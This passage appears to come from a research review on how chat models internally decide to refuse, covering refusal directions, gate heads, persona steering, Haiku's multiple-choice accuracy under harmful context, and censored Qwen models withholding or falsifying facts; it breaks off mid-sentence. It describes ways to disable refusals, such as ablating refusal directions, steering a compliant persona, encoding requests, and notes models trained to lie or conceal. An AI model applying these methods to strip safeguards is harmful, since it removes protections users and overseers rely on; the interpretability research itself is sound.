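Across 78 pairs drawn from 13 chat models, the median Π for Latent Guard's score was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. For the probability that the first word opens a refusal, a direct reading of the plan, it was 0.45. These results support Zhao and colleagues' main distinction. At the end of the prompt, the score was almost independent of the model's own decision in the first 30% of the layers and began to follow it 40–50% of the way through.

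It is less certain that the first reading reflects a "belief". The test cannot detect a plan to refuse that all the models share, and similar safety training could give them one. The reading is also fragile. Mishra and colleagues reworded harmful requests to sound acceptable and harmless ones to sound alarming. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, Latent Guard ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 65% of the time, while a classifier that only counts words and word pairs did so 75% of the time. A linear probe on the same hidden states reached 81%, but so did the better of two classifiers that had access only to the text. The network may therefore represent little about harm at this position beyond what can be inferred from the wording.

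Searching for stock refusal phrases can also miscount evasive replies as answers. Mishra and colleagues had people check 135 replies to harmful prompts that such a search had counted as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial, sanitized or refusals in other words. Zhao and colleagues also identified refusals by stock phrases, so some of the harmful instructions they labeled "accepted" may have received evasive replies.

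### A gate and its amplifiers

These studies give a position and an approximate depth for the decision, but they don't identify the parts of the network that produce it. Frank searched for those parts in three released chat models: Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Frank used 120 prompts that were harmful requests or concerned politically censored topics, and paired each with a similarly worded control on a harmless subject.

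An obvious way to start is to measure how much each attention head directly favours a refusal. If x is what a head adds to the residual stream at the last position, its direct contribution is roughly

x · (average of the rows of U for refusal tokens − row of U for the first token of the control's answer)

where U is the unembedding matrix. The heads with the largest contributions in Qwen were in the last layers. The head in layer 17 of 36 that helps to start a refusal ranked only 292nd out of 1,152, because it works mainly by influencing other heads.

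Frank therefore narrowed the candidates by weakening a direction for sensitive content in individual heads, and then exchanged their activations between the paired prompts. The effect was measured on the text that the model would write for the control. Let L be the negative log-probability of that text, which is normally higher after the sensitive prompt than after the control. The difference between the two is the gap to explain:

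gap = L(sensitive) − L(control)

necessity = [L(sensitive) − L(sensitive, with the head's activation from the control)] / gap

sufficiency = [L(control, with the head's activation from the sensitive prompt) − L(control)] / gap

A head whose necessity and sufficiency are both positive is a candidate for what Frank calls a gate, a part that helps start the refusal signal. Finally, Frank disabled the gate and measured whether later heads then contributed less to a refusal.

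| Model | Layer of the gate head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

All three gates are roughly 40–50% of the way through their networks, about where Mishra and colleagues found that hidden states begin to follow the decision. In Qwen, the gate comes just after the layers where a signal for sensitive content forms, and it draws mainly on the sensitive word in the prompt. The later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers, draw mostly on formatting tokens and strengthen the existing signal.

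"Necessity" and "sufficiency" have much weaker meanings here than in ordinary use. Exchanging the gate's activation in Qwen closed only about 1% of the gap, so nearly all of the difference between the prompts reached the output in other ways. The result was very unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 randomized versions of the data matched it. But Frank tested only ten heads this way, and one of the others could have a larger effect. MLPs also supplied about 23% of the direct contribution to refusal, and the study does not break down that share.

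The effect on actual replies was correspondingly small. People labelled 33 replies by Phi-4-mini to harmful requests in each condition. The unmodified model refused all 33, and it still refused 32 when Frank intervened on the gate alone. Intervening on ten heads spread across layers reduced refusals to eight. In Gemma, even a wider intervention reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29. Refusal in these models evidently doesn't depend on a single component.

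The internal signal can also be present without a refusal. On a set of 120 politically sensitive prompts, the unmodified Qwen model refused only nine. The circuit found in Qwen therefore makes refusal words more likely when a prompt is sensitive, but it usually doesn't produce a refusal.

When Frank encoded the requests, the models mostly treated them as puzzles and did not refuse. At the gate's layer, the encoded requests looked like harmless ones. In Phi, the signal for harmful content rose only in much later layers, where the gate could no longer respond to it. Inserting the gate's activation from the plain version of each request raised Phi's refusals from 0 to 58 of 120, by an automated count, but restored none in Qwen. In Phi at least, the gate can start a refusal when the rest of the network is able to continue it, a larger role than one would infer from its 3% sufficiency.

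### From a signal in the middle to a refusal at the end

If the decision begins around the middle layers, later layers still have to turn it into words. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied this in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many alternative MLPs and use only a few for each token.

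They found a direction for harm in the middle of the 19-layer network that was nearly the same across six languages. At layer 11, the English direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with those for Indian languages. The difference between hidden states from replies in which the model refused and those in which it complied was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. The length of this difference grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18.

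These lengths exaggerate how late the refusal appears. Hidden states generally get longer with depth because every layer adds to them, and in this model those at layer 18 are unusually long. Steering is a better guide to the timing. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction to the hidden states for harmful requests that the model would otherwise have answered. The model then refused 93% of the time when the direction was added at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. By about two-thirds of the way through the network, a new indication of harm had much less effect.

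Kompella and Mahajan's intervention worked only if they repeated it at every token the model wrote. When they applied it in a single pass at layer 10, the logit lens showed refusal words becoming more likely at that layer, but the gain had disappeared by the last layer. They conclude that the model arrives at a refusal over the course of generation, though this may be true only of models that write out their reasoning before they reply. In a partial check on another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a late layer also contributed strongly to refusal words. That check could not test the claim about generation because the model was not reasoning before its replies.

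A refusal signal that has formed in the middle layers can still fail to reach the output. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona from prompts that told the model to be compliant or not. Adding it at one late layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. The persona direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so adding it did not simply cancel the refusal signal. The model also did not simply give an answer it had been withholding, since 42% of the replies complied and 56% were incoherent or otherwise defective.

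Zhong and Li's strongest-looking result is that removing the persona direction at the same layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. But the first operation nearly undoes the intervention by definition. If v is the persona direction, with length one, and a is the strength of the steering, then adding v to a hidden state h and removing it again gives

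(h + a·v) − [(h + a·v)·v] v = h − (h·v) v

The added term disappears whatever its size. Removing the direction two layers earlier did not help, as expected, because the researchers had not yet added it. Removing it two layers after the addition is the informative test, because by then the network has had a chance to use the added vector. This restored refusals to 85.9%, and removing it another two layers later restored them to 49.8%. The persona direction evidently takes effect over several late layers.

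Adding the refusal direction before the persona direction did not restore refusals either, but adding it at two later layers brought them back to 65.5%. Late layers can therefore block a refusal that earlier layers have prepared. The experiment doesn't show that a persona normally controls refusals at this depth, because Zhong and Li chose where to add the persona direction.

### How much of the model's moral knowledge a refusal uses

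A network may represent much more about a request than its refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo 3 7B, using 42 pairs of similar requests that differed in whether a moral judgment would approve of them. The experiment copied part of the hidden state from one request to the other and measured how far this moved the model towards refusal and towards disapproval. The copied part lay in a "moral subspace", a set of directions computed from moral and neutral texts. For k of these directions,

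R(k) = effect of copying only those k directions / effect of copying the whole hidden state

| Number of directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Copying more directions of moral content kept changing the judgment, but after three directions it had no further effect on refusal. A single direction for harm affected refusal about as much (0.33) as the whole moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a signal for harm and on little else that the model represents about right and wrong. The sample is small, and a direct comparison of the two effects could not rule out that they were equal. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a related test, so the experiment measured an internal tendency to refuse more than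 actual refusals.

The result did not hold for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying moral content affected refusal (0.85) as much as judgment (0.79), and the comparison in Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive. The models also differed in when the decision became fixed. At layer 16 of 32 in Llama, copying in harmful content still raised the tendency to refuse, but copying in harmless content no longer reliably lowered it. In OLMo, copying in harmless content still had an effect at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson measured the decision. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the reasoning text could change the decision in either direction.

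OLMo's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, so Reblitz-Richardson could trace when these representations formed. The moral subspace was essentially complete by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated it by about 40°, and later stages left it unchanged. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model. This agrees with Du and colleagues, who compared base and chat models and found that post-training had built a largely new mechanism for refusing.

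### Different training, different circuits

The models in these studies had different mixtures of training, which may explain some of the disagreement. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the models themselves, applying three methods to each of the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second was supervised fine-tuning on examples that explain why a request is safe or harmful before replying. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which, like DPO, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

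In all three models, the refusal direction differed between training methods. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with explanations. Patching individual parts of the fine-tuned Llama models also gave different results for each method. After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest effect came from an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After training with explanations, it came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over many MLPs.

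The models also behaved differently. On one set of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, Llama gave an unsafe reply 34% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 7% after training with explanations and 1% after ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the internal differences to the training method. Their claim is more convincing for the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning than for ORPO, which needed pairs of replies and so used a different selection of data. None of the three methods was RLHF, so the results may not apply to it.

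In all nine trained models, patching whole layers had its greatest effect near the end of the network. This is compatible with the evidence for a decision around the middle, because the last layer's vector at the final position completely determines the next word. A patch there will transfer a refusal no matter which layer it originated in.

### Whether an answer had formed by then

In these models, detecting a harmful request, routing it to a refusal and expressing that refusal are separate steps. A network can represent a request as harmful and still comply, refuse a request that it represents as harmless, or prepare a refusal that late layers then block. The experiments don't show whether the network had also worked out an answer, because they measured refusal words, the probability of a harmless continuation, or the proportion of replies that were refusals, and didn't track the content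 of any withheld answer.

A model's compliance after an intervention is poor evidence that it had already computed an answer. Gemma 7B stopped refusing a request for bomb-making instructions once its refusal direction was removed, but it gave a harmless recipe based on baking soda, with no sign of an accurate answer. Arditi and colleagues found that the modified models kept nearly all of their ability on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests use questions that the original models would have answered anyway.

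Some of the material for an answer probably forms even when the model refuses. If a question names its subject before it reveals a harmful purpose, the network gathers its associations with the subject as it would for "Beats Music". A refusal signal could only affect the next step, where the network would extract one of those associations as the answer.

In the older models that Geva and colleagues studied, information about the subject of a question reached the last position in the middle and upper layers. If chat models work similarly, this happens at about the same depth as the decision to refuse. The refusal might then prevent the model from extracting the answer, run alongside the extraction, or override its result. To tell which, researchers need questions with known answers, so that they can look for the answer in the hidden states while the model withholds it. Goel and colleagues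 did this with multiple-choice questions.

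## Experiments in which the withheld answer is known

When a model refuses to write a page of instructions, nobody knows exactly which words it would have written. If a question has a short, known answer, researchers know what to search for, and they can then change part of the network to see whether the model gives that answer.

The model must also have the answer. *Did you lie?*, a study by Cooney, Africa and Irving from the UK AI Security Institute, examined models that researchers had trained to lie or to conceal something. For many of these models, it found too little evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said. Such a model may have learned only to produce a certain sentence, in which case its hidden states may not contain the true answer. A good safeguard is to ask the same model the same question in a setting where it does answer.

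### How a model picks an option

Multiple-choice questions suit this kind of experiment because researchers have a fairly detailed account of how at least one chat model answers them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. A "correct answer" feature was active at the tokens of the 1945 option. At the last position, where the model chooses a letter, other features indicated that a multiple-choice answer was due. A small set of attention heads matched those features with the correct-answer feature and carried the letter B to that position. When the researchers weakened the correct-answer feature on option B and added it to another option, the model's choice shifted to that option.

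To find out why a head attends to one option and not another, they split its attention score into parts. If h_q is the hidden state at the answering position and h_k the hidden state at an option, the score before softmax is

score = h_qᵀ W h_k

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each hidden state is roughly a sum of features, h_q ≈ Σ aᵢfᵢ and h_k ≈ Σ bⱼgⱼ, so

score ≈ Σ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ)

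Each term measures how much one feature at the answering position and one feature at the option together raise or lower the head's attention. The parts of the hidden state that the features do not reconstruct also contribute to the score.

A correct-answer feature can be active even if the network didn't work out the answer independently. When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found no clear sign that it first derived the colour of bananas and then compared it with "yellow". Some attention heads responded to the match between "banana" and "yellow", and others to a mismatch such as "banana" and "red". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again apparently without calculating the sum. A multiple-choice prompt already contains the right answer, so the network only has to recognize it. For these questions, "computed" means that the hidden states represent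 which option is right, which is a weaker requirement than producing the answer to an open question.

### Accuracy under harm pressure

In November 2025, Goel and colleagues tested the same model on 129 questions, each with two options. They paired every question with a sentence in which the user states a harmful purpose. Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly without these sentences, but only 62 (48.1%) with them. The base model scored 100% even with the harmful sentences, so the effect comes from training after pretraining. Haiku is a finished chat model, and the experiment does not link the effect to a particular training method.

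The figure of 48.1% is close to what guessing would produce. A model that guessed would get 64.5 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(129 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7

so a score of 62 would be unremarkable. A late step that reversed every choice would have pushed accuracy towards zero. The score alone can't exclude a step that reverses about half of the choices and leaves the rest alone, since that would also give about 48%. To exclude it, the researchers had to look inside the model.

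They considered three explanations. First, the harmful sentence might change which option the model represents as correct. Second, the attention heads might still carry the right option forward, but a later component might reverse the choice. Third, a refusal signal might prevent the heads from attending to the right option. The second explanation is the output-stage view applied to multiple choice, and the third is the intermediate possibility.

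To test the first explanation, Goel and colleagues added up the activation of the correct-answer feature over the tokens of each option. The harmful sentence weakened the feature, but it was still stronger on the right option in about 93% of cases. It was stronger on the wrong option in the remaining questions, about nine in total. Haiku got 67 questions wrong, so the feature was still stronger on the right option in at least 58 of them.

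The attention heads were less reliable. They attended mostly to the right option when there was no harmful sentence, but when there was one, they gave the two options similar attention, often with slightly more to the wrong one. The model was therefore already passing the wrong letter toward the output before the last layers could have reversed the answer. Goel and colleagues conclude that this rules out a late reversal, and it at least rules one out as the main cause.

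The evidence for the third explanation came from weakening one feature that stood out at the answering position. The researchers call it "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary text, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Weakening it raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93% and turned the heads' attention back towards the right options. Weakening it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well.

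The narrower intervention is more informative because it changes what the heads search for and leaves the options alone. If it acts at the answering position, where these heads pick an option, it can't have altered the hidden states at the options, which come earlier in the prompt. Those states must then have already contained the information about which option was right.

### How the refusal feature misdirects attention

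Goel and colleagues found that the refusal feature interacted with features for harmful content at the options. This interaction lowered attention and was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. They found almost no direct interaction between the refusal feature and the correct-answer feature.

An option's attention score thus has a part that rises with correctness and a part that falls with apparent harm. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that correctness adds 3 to the score of the right option and nothing to that of the wrong one. If the head divides its attention between these two options, the right one receives

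1 / (1 + e^(−3)) ≈ 95%

Now suppose that the refusal feature subtracts 4 from the right option, which looks dangerous in this context, and 0.8 from the wrong one. The scores become −1 and −0.8, and the right option's share falls to

1 / (1 + e^(0.2)) ≈ 45%

The contribution from correctness hasn't changed, but the head now slightly favours the wrong option. In this account, the network chooses based on how harmful each option looks, rather than by identifying the right answer and avoiding it. That would explain why accuracy ended up near chance.

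If this account were complete, weakening the harm feature on the right option should help as much as weakening the refusal feature, but it did not consistently restore the right answer. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but only when the researchers steered more layers and started earlier in the network. They suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over many features and layers. The refusal feature also interacted with parts of the hidden state that their features couldn't reconstruct, and they have not worked out how. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

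Even so, the experiment is the best evidence so far for the intermediate possibility. Haiku represented the right option on most of the questions it got wrong, which contradicts the upstream view. Its attention heads didn't reliably select that option, so the last layers had no correct choice to override.

### How far the result extends

In letter counting, by contrast, the last layers do override the right answer. Language models often miscount the letters in a word, but *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that probes could still read the character count from their hidden states. The logit lens showed later layers increasingly suppressing the right answer, with most of the effect in the last two. The final layer raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 30% in a Qwen model and 7% in a Llama model. Existing methods can therefore detect output-stage overrides in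 language models, although this one has nothing to do with safety training.

The multiple-choice format may itself favour a refusal mechanism that acts in earlier layers. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) traced the choice of an answer letter in open models to a few middle layers. If a model normally selects the letter there, a refusal signal has to interfere by that point or reverse the choice afterwards. Haiku's refusal feature acts on middle-layer heads, which fits this pattern. But if a model normally selects an answer in later layers, a refusal signal might be able to interfere later too.

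The effect also varies greatly between models. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a similar test of Qwen3.6-27B, an open chat model, on biology and chemistry questions. The researchers first asked each question 15 times without a harmful statement and kept it only if the model gave the same answer at least 12 times. They then asked each remaining question five times with a harmful statement added. They counted the answer as changed if at least four replies gave a different letter, and as unchanged if at least four gave the original. They excluded refusals and mixed results. The answer changed in 73 cases and stayed the same in 3,983.

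These figures aren't directly comparable with Haiku's 48.1%, because the criterion excludes questions that the model answers inconsistently. A model that guessed between two options would be counted as "changed" 19% of the time and "unchanged" equally often. For Qwen, unchanged answers outnumbered changed ones by about 55 to 1, so harmful statements evidently didn't make it guess. Qwen often wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse, then answered truthfully anyway.

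Goel and colleagues looked for the same mechanism outside multiple choice. When a user lists medical symptoms and wants a diagnosis, Haiku typically declines and recommends a doctor. The refusal feature had a similar negative interaction with a feature for symptoms, and the model didn't attend to the symptoms by default. The model behaved similarly when a user wanted a fake invoice and it offered a template for a legitimate one.

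These cases might support the upstream view more than the multiple-choice experiment does. A multiple-choice prompt contains the answer, so blocking attention to it leaves the answer represented but unused. A list of symptoms contains only the evidence for a diagnosis, so if the same mechanism stops the heads from collecting that evidence, the network may never work out a diagnosis. Goel and colleagues did not test whether the hidden states contained a diagnosis.

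### Facts that censored models withhold

Researchers can use politically censored topics to test models on open-ended questions. Several Chinese developers release chat models that refuse, deflect or give false answers when asked about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Historians and journalists have documented these events, so researchers can check whether a reply is accurate. As with Haiku, researchers can't use experiments on these models to attribute the behaviour to one training method.

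Frank intervened on four of the nine models in the censorship study, using a direction for political sensitivity and a variant of ablation:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

This multiplies the part of the hidden state along v by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 removes that part, which is ordinary ablation, and a larger α reverses its sign. For example, if that part was 4 and α is 3, it becomes −8. Frank always used an α greater than 1 in the experiments on Qwen3-8B, which pushed the model away from political sensitivity as well as removing it.

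People then classified the replies. The three models in the first two rows are GLM-4, a small DeepSeek-R1 model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

| Replies | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive | Wrong event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, unmodified (32 replies) | 47% | 16% | 19% | 0% |
| Three models after the intervention (32 replies) | 53% | 22% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after the intervention (96 replies) | 1% | 0% | 1% | 39% |

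Frank concludes that the three models answer correctly once the censorship direction is removed. But most of their replies were accurate or partly factual both before and after the intervention, and the number of accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. Phi-4-mini also served as a Western control in the study, so we can learn little from its accurate answers about how a censored model withholds facts. The results show that the intervention left the models' knowledge usable, but they are weak evidence that it released answers the models had already prepared.

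Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but named the wrong events, substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period of open criticism in China in the 1950s. A further 20% of its replies gave the wrong date. Frank attributes these errors to the overlap between the model's censorship and its factual knowledge. Another of Frank's results fits this explanation. A direction computed from a single topic stopped nearly all refusals on that topic, but one computed from eight topics lowered refusals only from 23.6% to about 18%. Much of what the single-topic direction represented may have been the topic itself.

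The strength of the intervention could also be part of the cause. The Qwen replies came from a series of strengths, the highest of which made the text less coherent, and 19% of the replies were garbled. Frank repeated the Qwen experiment on separate prompts because some prompts used to choose the strength had also appeared in the test. The repeat doesn't settle the question, because the unmodified model refused none of the new prompts and so the intervention had no refusals to remove.

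GLM-Z1, another model from Zhipu, certainly stores some of the facts it withholds. It refused 3 of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese but answered all 32 in English, with detailed and accurate history. As with a reworded request, the English answers don't show that the network computed the answers while it was refusing in Chinese.

### From refusals to slanted answers

A censored model can answer a sensitive question instead of refusing. Frank compared four Qwen models on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda).

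| Model | Release | Refusals | Average slant of other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on parallel questions about Western countries, such as the shootings at Kent State University in 1970. The evidence for a shift away from refusals comes from few questions and one developer, and refusals rose before they fell. The ratings probably also exaggerate the slant. In a separate set of 96 replies, Gemini labelled 43 as politically evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14. But people who reviewed the Chinese replies of four models found propaganda in 94% of those from Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from the DeepSeek model.

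A refusal requires only that the network detect a forbidden topic, but a slanted answer requires it to select another account of the same event. The network might compute the true account and then select the approved one instead, or it might retrieve the approved account directly, as it retrieves any other text it has learned. Neither the slant score nor the number of refusals can distinguish between these two possibilities.

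### Drawing out censored knowledge

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, measured how much censored models know about such topics. They wrote 90 test questions and used an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, to collect more than 1,500 facts that answer them. They kept only facts that recurred in its replies and that a second model confirmed. Their main subjects were two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. They chose questions that the models often answered falsely over questions that the models always refused, so the results concern falsehoods more than refusals.

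An average reply from the larger model mentioned 45% of the relevant facts. Over ten replies to each question, the model stated 69% of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. The smaller model's figures were 14% and 26%. Repeated sampling alone therefore reveals knowledge that is missing from a single reply.

Training the smaller model to be honest about unrelated subjects produced the largest gain, raising the share of facts it gave over ten replies from 26% to 73%. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the model's weights. By the standard Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed, this is good evidence that the model stored them. The honesty of the examples may not account for the whole gain. Training on ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, perhaps because any further training weakens the censorship.

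To test the effect of removing the refusal direction, Casademunt and colleagues used publicly released versions of the models with that direction removed and light retraining to repair damage. The smaller model's refusals fell from 17.6% of its replies to 0.6%, but the share of replies with at least one false claim rose from 45% to 58%. If each refusal had withheld a true answer that the model had already selected, removing refusals should have produced more true claims and no additional false ones. Some of this model's refusals were evidently preventing false answers.

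The models were also good at recognizing their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the larger model its own replies as another model's work, it separated truthful from untruthful ones with 86% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. GPT-4.1 mini reached 92%. The smaller model did nearly as well, but it did badly when asked directly about its previous reply. It said it had told a falsehood after 21% of untruthful replies and 52% of truthful ones.

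This classification happens in a separate run, after the false statement has been written. A linear probe gave evidence from closer to the moment of writing, because it read hidden states from the replies themselves. The researchers fitted it on harmless statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. On the censored replies, its accuracy was 71% for the larger model and 83% for the smaller one. The hidden states therefore contain some sign that a censored statement is false. But a censored model might register that a claim is false without representing the true one, just as Haiku could recognize a mismatch between "banana" and "red" without first deriving "yellow".

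Casademunt and colleagues also tried to recover the missing facts with a sparse autoencoder. Most of the active features only reflected the words that activated them, though a few seemed to add information. They don't rule out the method working on other models. Their strongest results therefore show that the model stores the facts, but not whether it computes them when it gives a false answer.

### Suppressed probabilities in Qwen

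If a censored fact reached the last layer and only the final conversion to words suppressed it, a small correction after that layer could bring it back. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tried such a correction on three Qwen3 models. The test used 31 true statements on sensitive topics, each with several false alternatives. The model's preference for the truth is

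margin = log P(true statement) − highest log P(false statement)

where the probability of a statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A positive margin means that the model finds the truth more likely than every alternative.

The unmodified Qwen3-8B preferred the truth on 14 of the 31 statements, including eight of the nine neutral ones but only one of the five provocative ones. Sanchez interprets this as suppression that grows with the intensity of the wording. However, the statements at different intensities also express different facts. The neutral statement about Tiananmen describes the use of military force in 1989, while the provocative one describes present-day censorship of the subject. The model may be less certain of the second fact.

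This was also a base model, so whatever lowered those margins happened before Qwen's chat and safety training. The margins therefore don't show that alignment suppressed the answers. Other evidence suggests that Qwen's later training does affect how it handles such topics. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's hidden states on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but not to questions that are sensitive in China. The same procedure left no such gap between the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The Qwen result shows that the chat version processes these questions differently, but not what happened to the withheld facts.

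The correction was an adapter, a small network with 786,432 parameters that adjusts the last hidden state before the model converts it to words. Sanchez trained it on 15 of the statements and tested it on the other 16, repeating this with five random divisions. It learned all 15 training statements every time. It produced a positive margin on 11–39% of the test statements, depending on the model's size and the type of adapter, compared with 6.5% without it.

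The adapter could have memorized the training statements without any help from the model, so learning them proves little. Their text is a few kilobytes at most, while the adapter holds about 1.6 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. The held-out statements are a better test, since the adapter had to use something in the hidden states to get them right. But the comparison with 6.5% is doubtful, because Qwen3-8B normally passes 45% of the full set, and random samples of that set should average about the same. The baseline is probably lower because Sanchez's scoring method converts hidden states to words with the model's input embeddings instead of running the model normally. With the adapter, the 8B model passed 11% or 22.5% of held-out statements, fewer than it normally passes without one.

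Sanchez also applied an adapter to the 14-billion-parameter chat model while it wrote replies to three sensitive questions. With the adapter, the model answered a question about Tiananmen with a general description of protests and demonstrations instead of a deflection, but it didn't mention the military response. This answer was more informative, but it doesn't show that the last layer already contained a full account.

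### Revealed or created

In all of these experiments, the missing answer appeared after researchers changed the network or its input. The answer may already have been present in the network, or the change may have caused the network to compute it. An intervention can also produce content that the model would never otherwise have generated in that context. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that strengthening certain political features in Qwen3-8B made it respond to the question "What's on your mind?" with Chinese government narratives. That response is not evidence that the model had been withholding those narratives.

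*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes one way this can happen. A network may contain "hidden pathways", parts that stay inactive on all ordinary inputs of a given kind but become active when an intervention pushes the hidden state outside its normal range. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron's output is max(0, h·v − 5) and that h·v never exceeds 3 in normal use. The neuron is always silent. If an experimenter adds 4 along v, its output can reach

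max(0, 3 + 4 − 5) = 2

and it starts to influence the reply. The experiment would then have found a mechanism that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Reversing a direction, as in Frank's experiments on Qwen3-8B, carries more of this risk than removing it, because the reversed state may be unlike any that the model normally produces.

A changed answer is therefore not enough to show that a direction is part of a computation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) argues that researchers who make this claim should also show that later steps use the altered value as the claim predicts. The multiple-choice work on Haiku comes closest to this standard. Goel and colleagues observed the correct-answer feature in the unmodified network while it was giving wrong answers, then restored the right answers by changing how attention heads search. Kamath and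 colleagues had already shown, on an ordinary question, that moving the feature to another option changes the model's answer to that option. Repeating their experiment under a harmful statement, with the refusal feature weakened, would test whether the restored answers depend on the same feature.

The censorship studies lack this combination. Frank intervened without first locating the withheld facts in the hidden states. Casademunt and colleagues changed the prompts or the weights, which started a new computation each time. Sanchez trained an adapter on examples that contained the answers.

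A stronger experiment would use a censored question with a one-word answer, such as the name of a city. Researchers would look for that name in the unmodified model's hidden states while it deflects, replace it with another city's name, and only then suppress the censorship in later layers. If the model gave the substituted name, it would be using the answer already represented there. If it gave the original name, it would have worked out the answer again from the question or used a copy the researchers had missed.

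## Why models decline when they are unsure

A model that refuses a harmful request usually stores something relevant to it, but a model that replies "I don't know" may have no answer to withhold. Suppose a chat model declines to name the author of an obscure novel. The name may be absent from its weights, so that no part of the network could compute it. The weights may store the name, but the network may recall it too weakly to rank it clearly above several wrong names. Or the network may recall the name, rank it above the alternatives, and still decline to give it. The output-stage view fits only this last case, where the reply conceals an answer the network has computed.

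Models often fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that precedes it in the article. It counted the fact as known only if the model also usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, including two that asked about it in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, frontier models failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models stored but didn't know without it. The standard for "known" is strict, since a model misses it by failing any one of the four questions. Even so, a model's failure to give a fact is poor evidence that its weights don't contain it.

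Declining for lack of knowledge may use some of the same mechanisms as refusing harmful requests. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, missing facts and harmful requests. For missing facts, they compared questions about real things, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, with the same questions about invented ones. Steering along any one of these directions in the middle layers changed how often the model declined all three kinds of prompt. The shared mechanisms may simply produce a declining reply, while what triggers them could still differ for each kind of prompt.

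### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal that tells a model whether it can recall anything about a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, to complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders trained on the base models, they then searched for features that separated the two groups at the last token of the name. A feature's score as a detector of unknown names was

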